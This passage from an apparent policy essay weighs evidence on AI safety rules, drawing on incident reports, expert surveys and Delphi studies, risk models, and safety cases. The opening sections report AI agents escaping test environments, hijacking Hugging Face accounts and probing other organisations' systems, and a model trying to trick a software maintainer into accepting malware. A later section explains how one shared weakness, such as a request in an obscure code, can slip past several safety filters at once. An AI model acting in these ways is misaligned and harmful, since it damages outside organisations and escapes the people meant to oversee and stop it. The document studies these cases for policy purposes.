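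The breach also tested whether OpenAI could learn from near misses, and its monitoring failed both to notice the danger and to act on it. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible for the breach only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

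A later incident suggests that OpenAI had fixed detection but not its response to alerts. According to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it. The state's allegations are unproven. If they are accurate, OpenAI would have met a rule that required only monitoring, even though the agent kept running. The rule would also have to require a response to alerts, such as an automatic stop.

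After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports that the test environments were supposed to be secure, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. This matches Woods and Seymour's point about implementation, because an inspector who asked only whether Anthropic isolated its tests might have concluded that it did.

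Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it includes the number of runs. Three breaches in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. But to judge how much isolation matters, a researcher would need to know how many runs had an open connection. The risk without isolation was 1% per run if 300 did, but about 0.002% if all of them did.

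Anthropic later disclosed other kinds of incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model tried to trick an outside software maintainer into accepting malware while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the model, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Hugging Face breach and the three that Anthropic found also happened during tests. Rules that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities therefore create some risk themselves, and anyone estimating the benefit of such a rule should subtract that risk.

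Researchers can learn more about reporting than about safeguards from other incidents. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. Some of the incidents cited in the lawsuit involved Australian government websites. If the figures are right, a researcher using public reports would have missed about two thirds of the cases, and those cases are unlikely to be a random sample. The 80 or more cases also weren't necessarily all successful attacks.

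Reports can also come late. AI agents made apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website on May 28 and June 9. The Associated Press reports that the Canadian government learned of the attempts on September 28 from Transluce, an outside research lab, which could not confidently say whose agents they were. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days would do little in such a case, because a developer can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed or doesn't know it caused.

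### Why incident reports can mislead

Incident reports describe cases where something failed. A safeguard that stops 99 attacks and misses one may appear in the record only once, as a failure. Cybersecurity has a further problem that Geer calls silent failure. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders may have had access to some systems for at least nine months before anyone noticed, according to the Atlantic Council. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and does nothing conspicuous could also go unrecorded.

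Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Agents probing Hugging Face in May now look like an obvious sign of what happened in July. To judge whether OpenAI should have acted, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts its staff saw that spring and how many of those preceded an incident. Ignoring the alerts was careless if there were five, but if there were 5,000, the better lesson may be that OpenAI needed a way to sort them.

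An incident can also have more than one cause, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better training, stronger isolation or a faster response to the warnings might each have prevented it. One incident can't show which of these would have been most reliable, so a legislature can't use it alone to decide which one to require.

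The companies involved write most of the reports, and they can also limit what outside researchers examine. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission thought OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough information about their incidents, and that it asked both for more.

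### What a reporting rule would have to collect

The reporting duties in current laws mostly serve to alert officials quickly. To rank AI safeguards as Woods and Seymour ranked security controls, researchers would need more than a description of each incident:

- **The safeguards in use at the time**, from a standard list, with how the developer had configured each one and whether it had switched any off.
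- **The requirements that applied**, and whether the developer had followed them.
- **The amount of safe operation under the same conditions**, such as the number of test runs with the same kind of model, safeguards and internet access. Every developer would have to report this regularly, including those with no incidents.
- **Near misses**, with what stopped each one.
- **The dates** when the incident began, when someone noticed it and when the developer reported it, and who noticed it first.
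- **The harm**, with a later update when the developer knows more.

Short deadlines conflict with the last item because a developer rarely knows the full harm within days. The Atlantic Council looked at nearly 200 cyber incident reports that American public companies had filed with the financial regulator and found that only seven included a cost estimate. It recommends requiring at least one later update with a revised estimate and an explanation of how the company reached it. It also wants a single federal office to collect the data and set common definitions.

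AI developers would need common definitions too. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports the lawsuit's claim that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One developer might record that as one incident and another as 700. Researchers would also need to see individual records, with the companies' names removed, because they can't link an outcome to a safeguard from yearly totals like those California plans to publish.

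Even with good records, there may be too few serious breaches to rank safeguards. At the rate Anthropic found, a study would need about 2.2 million test runs with a safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguard halved the number of breaches. Each group would be about 16 times as large as the set of runs Anthropic searched. If near misses were 100 times as common as breaches, 22,000 runs in each group would be enough to detect a halving of near misses. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't when agents work together. Near misses are still the most promising way to rank safeguards, provided that the safeguards that prevent them also prevent breaches.

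Near misses are also the easiest events for a company to leave out, because often nobody else knows about them. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so a developer that keeps a careful count of its own failures may be creating evidence against itself. A legislature that wants the data could bar regulators from penalizing a company for a near miss it reports promptly, while keeping penalties for concealing one.

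## Asking experts

Incident records will be sparse for years, and for the worst harms they may never be enough. Policymakers who have to decide sooner mostly rely on expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid for biological weapons. Evaluators can study past cyberattacks to learn how they unfold, but there have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts have to work out how such an attack might unfold and then judge how a safeguard would change it.

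Experts' judgement can still be useful, because much of what they know is not in any dataset. For example, a virologist knows which laboratory steps beginners tend to get wrong, and a former inspector knows how companies behave before an inspection. But asking experts adds no new observations of harm, and their answers depend on what they have seen and read and on how researchers word the questions.

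In a survey, each expert answers once and alone. In a Delphi study, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and repetition removes disagreements that arose only because people read a question differently. Repetition can also pull people towards the middle, and an outsider can't tell from the final answers alone whether dissenters changed their answers because they learned something or because they gave in to the group.

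### Almost everything gets endorsed

In the fullest survey of which measures reduce AI risk, from 2024, researchers asked 76 experts about 27 measures from the literature. The questions covered four areas: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts thought a broad range of the measures would be effective, and at least 91% considered each one technically feasible.

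More than 60% of the experts agreed in all four areas that three measures would work: incident reports combined with sharing of security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three mainly produce information. Each also appeared in more than 40% of the combinations that the experts put together when asked which measures they would prefer.

An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), had found even more agreement. The researchers asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that the leading companies should adopt a given practice. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings. For each of seven practices, including red-teaming and third-party audits of models,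 98% agreed.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. It is easier to agree that companies should commission audits than to agree on who should carry them out and what should happen if a model fails. The median respondent also finished the survey in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. The researchers asked whether companies should adopt each practice, and people may favour one because it is cheap or seems responsible, even if they doubt that it prevents much harm.

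The 2024 survey did cover effectiveness, but the share of experts who agree that a measure helps doesn't show how much it helps. Suppose all 76 experts think an incident register would cut a risk by 2%, while half of them think a strict security rule would cut it by 40% and the other half think the rule would do nothing. The register would get 100% agreement and the rule 50%, even though the experts' average estimate for the rule would be 20%, ten times that for the register.

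When a panel endorses nearly every measure, its endorsement is weak evidence that a measure works. Suppose a panel endorses 90% of the measures that would work and 80% of those that wouldn't. A legislator who gave a measure a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 53% after an endorsement. A rejection is stronger evidence and should lower the estimate to 33%.

Experts' answers also depend on the instructions they get. In 2024, the researchers told the experts to assume that companies would carry out each measure well and that competent regulators would oversee it. This was a reasonable way to keep the 76 experts from each imagining a different kind of enforcement, but it removed much of what determines whether a requirement works. In the earlier example, a testing duty cut risk by 8%, or by 20% if someone acted on every discovery. Experts who followed the instructions would have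 had something like the 20% in mind.

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted 29 European experts in a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that maps disagreements instead of trying to resolve them. The experts agreed on only a few points, including that implementation and enforcement will matter more than technical details or scope in determining whether AI regulation lasts.

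### What the dissent reveals

Defenders of surveys fairly reply that even when experts' general enthusiasm is uninformative, the exceptions help a legislature see where requiring a practice might meet objections or confusion. In the 2023 survey, 16.2% of respondents disagreed that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one. Support was weakest for notifying other AI companies before a release, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, probably because many had never heard of the frameworks Schuett and colleagues gave as examples.

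Some of the disagreement was also between people in different jobs. Respondents from AI companies rated notifying a government before deployment 0.5 on average, while academics rated it 1.5. The difference was not statistically significant in this small sample, but it is worth checking in a larger one. Across all 50 practices, company staff were the most favourable group, so the high agreement didn't come from outsiders making demands of the industry.

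Questions that ask experts to choose a combination of measures, like the one in the 2024 survey, get more information from each respondent because limited space on the list makes them prioritize. They can also reveal overlap between measures, since an expert who thinks two measures do the same job will pick only one. How much it means that a given share of experts picked a measure depends on the length of the lists. If experts chose at random from 27 measures, each measure would appear on 19% of lists of five and 37% of lists of ten, so a share of 40% would be more than twice the chance level for lists of five but close to chance for lists of ten.

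Ranking questions can also force people to report differences they don't believe in. Ojanen and colleagues used them in their first round but dropped them for the second, after some experts complained that the questions were hard to answer and that they considered many of the options equal.

### Two Delphi studies

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these panels, a three-round Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed every round. They rated 24 kinds of risk rather than individual measures, with each expert rating risks in their own fields. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or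 more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. These five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate everything a second time, assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%. But the researchers deliberately left the efforts unspecified, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, so no part of that ten-point drop can be attributed to a particular requirement. The severity scores also fell by suspiciously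 similar amounts for problems as different as false information and bioweapons. The experts may have lowered their scores by roughly the same amount for every risk simply because something was being done.

The study therefore did not determine which mitigations work. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable mitigations are.

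For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, 24 American experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They were not optimistic that most of them were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over time. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term, and so far they have been right.

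This result seems to contradict the 2024 survey, where at least 91% thought every measure feasible, probably because the two groups understood "feasible" differently. The experts in 2024 judged whether a measure was technically possible, assuming a competent regulator was already in place. RAND's panel judged laws and policies in the United States of early 2025. A legislator who quotes either result should say which kind of feasibility it concerns.

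### Asking how much

Few researchers have asked experts how much a safety measure would reduce risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

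The researchers then described a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. Finally, they added two sets of measures. Frontier developers had to keep their models' weights closed and guard against jailbreaks, and companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. The median then fell to 0.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on its study. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

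This answer is much more useful to a legislature than a percentage of experts who agree, because the legislature can weigh the reduction in risk against the cost. Risk modellers can also use such probabilities as inputs. But the experts estimated what the measures would achieve once in place, not what a law requiring them would add.

People may also be poor at answering questions about hypothetical situations. The same experts estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

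If the 1.5% was right, a panel asked after that date should have given a similar figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people nearly the same question later in 2025, with a slightly broader definition of the disaster, and the median answer was 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The panels were different, so the comparison is rough. People may overestimate how much a development will matter when they are asked to imagine that development alone. The estimated benefit of the safeguards could be too high for the same reason.

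### When experts are wrong together

The 77 forecasters also had to predict something that researchers could check: the results of the laboratory trial with novices by Hong and colleagues.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

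The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy and that one trial can't show that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject.

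Experts have been wrong in both directions. They expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written virology test, and then expected it to help people in the laboratory more than it did. A policymaker therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that forecasts always overstate the risk or always understate it.

Averaging many answers cancels errors only if they are unrelated. Experts on AI safety read the same papers, attend the same workshops and often work for organisations with the same funders. Schuett and colleagues admit that their selection probably favoured people they already knew. If *r* is the average correlation between two experts' errors, a panel of *n* experts is worth:

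number of independent experts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

The table applies this to the sizes of the panels described above. The correlations are assumptions.

| Correlation between errors | 51 experts | 76 experts | 272 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 76 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

If experts' errors are even modestly correlated, surveying another 200 people from the same circles adds almost nothing. A survey of security experts in 2000, for example, would very likely have found strong agreement in favour of compulsory regular password changes, which security guidance now often advises against. A few aviation engineers or bank inspectors would probably add more, provided that they understood the question.

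A Delphi study can make this problem harder to see. After forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. They may have learned from the results or copied one another, but we can't tell which because they received both kinds of information at once.

### A better survey

Most of these faults come from the design, and researchers could correct them at moderate cost. They could start by asking how much a specific rule would reduce risk under realistic enforcement. For the Illinois audit duty, the question might be: "Of every 100 serious security breaches that large AI developers would have over five years without this duty, how many will it prevent, given the enforcement you expect?" Each expert would give a best estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.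 The researchers should allow negative numbers, because a rule can cause more breaches than it prevents. They could also ask separately how many developers would change their conduct and how well the changes would work. The answers would show whether experts disagree about the companies or about the safeguard.

The survey should include decoys, which are plausible measures that good evidence has already shown to do little. One could be a rule that staff with access to model weights must change their passwords every three months. Another could be adding false information about biological threats to training data, which failed when O'Brien and colleagues tried it. In the example of the panel that endorsed 80% of useless measures, a researcher would get that figure from the panel's answers about decoys. Some respondents will recognise a decoy, so a survey needs several, mixed with measures that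 good evidence supports.

Researchers should also score the experts on questions that resolve within a year or two. Suitable questions include how many critical incidents California will count in its next yearly report, or how many hours the UK's AI Security Institute will need to break the next leading model's safeguards. A standard score for a 90% range, where lower is better, is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

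For example, 5.2% of novices succeeded with AI, so an expert who had given a range of 2% to 20% would score 18. One who had given 10% to 40% would score 126, made up of 30 for the width of the range and 96 for missing the result. The formula penalises both vagueness and false confidence. Researchers could then give more weight to the experts with the lowest scores, or at least report their answers separately.

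Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known answers to identify the most accurate participants. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. However, with only 12 questions from a single trial, luck could have had a large effect on who ranked highest. People who predict next year's incident count well may also be no better than others at estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

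Finally, researchers should require experts to give their reasons, as Saeri and colleagues did but Schuett and colleagues did not. If 40 people support audits and 35 of them cite the same trial in Gujarat, readers can see that the panel has roughly one piece of evidence and can judge how well it applies to AI. In a Delphi study, researchers should publish the first-round answers and reasons alongside the final ones, so that readers can check whether the experts who changed their minds had seen a new argument or only the group's average answer.

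## Risk models and safety cases

An expert who estimates how much a rule would reduce harm has to consider many steps at once, from what developers would change to what attackers would try next. A risk model sets out each step from hazard to harm separately and puts a number on it. A researcher can then estimate the effect of a requirement by changing only the numbers it would alter, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they think is wrong.

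Researchers can build a risk model for a harm that has never happened, but they have little data to put in it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses to estimate the risks of power plants.

A simple example is ransomware, where criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The expected yearly loss is:

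expected loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per successful attack

The figures below are invented. The last column gives a requirement that might bring each factor back down.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Requirement that might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 200 | 240 | Checks on who may use the strongest hacking tools |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 | Monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones |
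| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | A filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1.1 million | Prompt warnings to likely victims |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $190 million | |

AI raises each factor by only 10% or 20%, but the expected loss nearly doubles because the increases multiply.

Suppose a law requires the filter, and the filter brings the chance of success back to 5%. The expected loss falls by about $32 million a year, to $158 million. Monitoring that brought attempts back to 10 would save the same amount. Both measures together would save $58 million, which is less than their separate savings added together, because each leaves less harm for the other to prevent.

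These savings depend on every attacker facing the filter. If the law makes only 30% of attackers face it, the filter saves $9.5 million, and it saves nothing if those attackers all switch to an unfiltered model.

The calculation also shows why it is worth measuring how much AI raises the chance of success. If AI raises it to 10%, a filter that brings it back to 5% for everyone saves $158 million a year, but the filter saves nothing if AI doesn't raise it.

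### Estimating the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The lead authors worked at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. Each model covers one type of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state hackers who steal secrets. All nine use the four factors in the table above and divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the models multiply the steps' probabilities to get the chance of success.

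To model the world without AI, the researchers used figures from security companies, police, government agencies and the specialist press, mostly from the two or three years before criminals began using AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

To estimate what AI adds, they used two sets of test tasks for AI systems, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that level. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

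Collecting the estimates took a lot of expert time. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, had ten factors and five tasks per set, so it could require 50 estimates from each person. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five invented experts.

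In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Losses were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so a requirement that acts on only one of them would probably leave much of the added risk.

The size of the increase is very uncertain. For the one scenario that both humans and Claude estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk. In two of them, AI seemed to reduce losses, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the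 original data and so left out some of the very large losses.

The human experts were not always consistent either. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that value. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The nine models also don't estimate how much any AI safeguard reduces risk. The researchers assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, reasoning that determined people can still get past the safeguards on leading systems. Like the laboratory trial with novices, the models therefore measure the danger a safeguard would have to remove. They also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, including using AI themselves.

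Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the ransomware example, AI adds $90 million to a loss of $100 million. A safeguard that kept half the attackers from getting any help from AI would save $45 million, which is half of what AI adds but only 24% of the total loss. Tests of how long experts need to break a safeguard could help estimate the new factor, but researchers would also need to know how long criminals are willing to keep trying.

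A similar model of biological attacks would have less certain inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the risk of such attacks in practice, because weapon makers face material barriers that good advice doesn't remove and because studies of how much AI helps people are difficult to run.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers often use several safeguards at once, so that each can catch what the others miss. Suppose a developer has two that each stop 90% of dangerous attempts, and a legislature is considering whether to require a third that is equally effective. If the safeguards fail independently, 10% of attempts get past the first and 10% of those get past the second, so 1% get through. The third would cut this to 0.1%.

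Now suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all the safeguards share. For example, a request in an obscure code might fool every filter that depends on a similar language model. The share of attempts that get through is then:

share getting through = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*

Here *c* is the share of attempts that defeat every safeguard, *n* is the number of safeguards, and *q* is the chance that any other attempt gets past a given safeguard. The table sets *q* so that each safeguard, tested alone, still stops exactly 90% of all attempts.

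| Attempts that defeat every safeguard | Get past two safeguards | Get past three safeguards | Reduction from adding the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 41% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |

If 5% of attempts defeat every safeguard, the third safeguard hardly helps. But a tester who tried the safeguards one at a time would find that each stops 90% of attempts in every row of the table. To find out whether a third safeguard is worth requiring, the tester has to run the same attacks against each safeguard separately and against all of them together. A study of 1,000 varied attempts could be large enough, because about 50 would get past all three safeguards in the last row, compared with about one if the safeguards were independent. The result could go out of date quickly, like other measurements of safeguards.

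Anthropic's tests of its classifiers provide part of this information. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. But the results don't include the output classifier's success rate when used alone, so they don't show how much the two classifiers overlap.

Safeguards of different kinds probably share fewer weaknesses than safeguards of the same kind. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of its filters, but a company that sells synthetic genetic material might still refuse the thief's order. A legislature that wants more protection may therefore do better to require a different kind of safeguard instead of another filter.

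### Safe design, guards and warnings

When engineers lack such measurements, they use a rule of thumb to choose safeguards. They first try to remove a hazard through safe design. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and people, and they use warnings only for the danger that remains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, sets out this order. The designer of a workshop saw, for instance, would first look for a way to do the job without an exposed blade, then fit a cover, and finally add a warning label. Safe design comes first because a cover can come off and a label works only if people read and obey it.

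Keeping dangerous material out of an AI model's training data is close to safe design. A filter that runs alongside the model is a guard, and a usage policy that forbids weapons work is a warning. Ranking safe design first, guards second and warnings last suits open-weight models fairly well, because users can leave off a filter, and the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested was much harder to undo.

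The ranking works less well for models that people can reach only through the developer's own service. In Anthropic's test, training a model to refuse dangerous requests stopped far fewer attacks than the two classifiers did. An engineer might expect the opposite, because training changes the model itself and a classifier is a filter added from outside. Developers can't confirm that training has removed a dangerous tendency as easily as an engineer can see that a saw's blade is gone.

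Removing the hazard can also remove much of what makes the product useful. For example, the knowledge of viruses that might help an attacker also helps medical researchers. Engineers can usually weigh this loss against the risk for a particular use, because they begin by defining what the product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that this is harder for general-purpose AI, whose capabilities depend on the prompts people write and the tools they connect to it. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

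An attacker also looks for ways around a safeguard, unlike a worker using a saw with a protective cover. The ranking can help in choosing which safeguards to test first, but it isn't evidence that a law requiring changes to training would prevent more harm than one requiring filters.

### A safety case, premise by premise

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

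Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a chatbot would not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. A simplified safety case might have these five premises.

| Premise | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The main danger is that the model would help a novice make a weapon | Biologists' study of the ways an attack could happen | The model may help skilled groups even more |
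| The filter stops the model from giving that help | Expert testers can't find a method that gets answers to all the dangerous questions | Someone finds one after release |
| Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers | Records of past attackers | A hostile state tries, or an expert shares a method with novices |
| Nobody can use the model without the filter | An outside test of the company's security | A thief copies the weights |
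| The company would notice and fix a new weakness before anyone used it to make a weapon | Drills in which staff attack the system without warning | An attacker finds a method that the monitoring misses |

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. The release might still be safe if one premise were false, but this argument would no longer show it. Listing the premises also shows which of them a requirement would support. For example, a law on weight security would make the fourth premise more likely to be true but would not affect the second.

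Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a prominent critic of safety cases. She worries that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports their argument and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She has also objected that advocates offer little data on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism of safety cases for AI from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that arguing for safety has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it makes people reason worse.

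Feakins and colleagues, who defend safety cases, reply that this criticism describes bad safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". In a good safety case, engineers start the argument when they begin designing the system, collect evidence of risk throughout, and keep revising the argument until the system is retired. They criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether to release a model that already exists. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also found a proposed AI safety case that had evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

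This reply deals with only part of Leveson's objection, because a company that starts its safety case early still wants to release the product. One proposal for AI is to have reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading both would fail, and the proposal directly addresses the company's bias.

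The reply does not supply the missing data either. Feakins and colleagues summarise the usual argument, which is that AI developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries do and techniques from those industries can carry over. But a technique can be in use for decades without reducing harm, as compulsory password changes were. Researchers could test part of the claim by planting serious flaws in descriptions of AI systems and giving the descriptions to two groups of reviewers, one with a safety case and the other with only the raw evidence. If the reviewers with the safety case missed more flaws, Leveson's worry would look justified.

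### Looking for gaps in a standard

Engineers have used the same kind of argument to examine standards themselves. A year before the Newcastle workshop on whether software standards work, Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, proposed a way to check a standard without waiting for failures:

1. Decide what people want to conclude about a product that meets the standard, even if the standard never states it.
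2. Write out the argument that leads from the standard's requirements to that conclusion, keeping to the standard's wording and leaving any gaps as they are.
3. Go through the argument looking for vague terms, hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence.
4. Return to the standard to check that each problem is really there and didn't come from copying the argument wrongly.

They tried this on the Common Criteria, the standard for evaluating computer security. Graydon found 173 possible problems and discarded 52 after checking them. Of the remaining 121, 60 were missing or inadequate evidence, 28 were poor or misleading explanations, and most of the other 33 were vague wording. The work took one researcher several weeks.

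Some of the gaps were basic. Evaluators might inspect a program's source code, but the standard did not require complete evidence that the developer had built the finished product from that code. At the highest level, developers had to give a mathematical proof about the design, but nobody had to show that the software used to check such proofs was reliable. The standard also let developers help choose which security checks their product would undergo, if they explained the choice. Under the evaluators' handbook, any explanation counted as correct unless it obviously contradicted the rest of the document.

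The number of problems found depends on who looks for them. Graydon was not a security specialist, and Graydon and Kelly could not prove objectively that the problems mattered. A gap in the argument shows where a certificate gives people less reason for confidence than they may think, but products that meet the standard may still be secure, since developers may do more than the standard requires.

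The method works on AI laws too. Suppose people want to conclude that a developer that passes the yearly audit in Illinois is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument needs at least four premises:

- Following the developer's framework would keep the risk low.
- The developer follows its framework.
- The auditor would notice if it didn't.
- Someone would then make the developer fix the problem.

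The audit provides evidence for the second premise. The rules on auditors' independence and access to documents support the third, and the penalties support the fourth. The audit clause doesn't support the first premise, because the auditor doesn't have to judge the framework itself. A legislature could fill this gap by requiring evidence that the framework's safeguards are sufficient.

### What company frameworks say about their safeguards

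SaferAI looked for such evidence in the frameworks of 12 companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

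The table gives the highest score any company received on the criteria that bear most directly on whether safeguards are sufficient.

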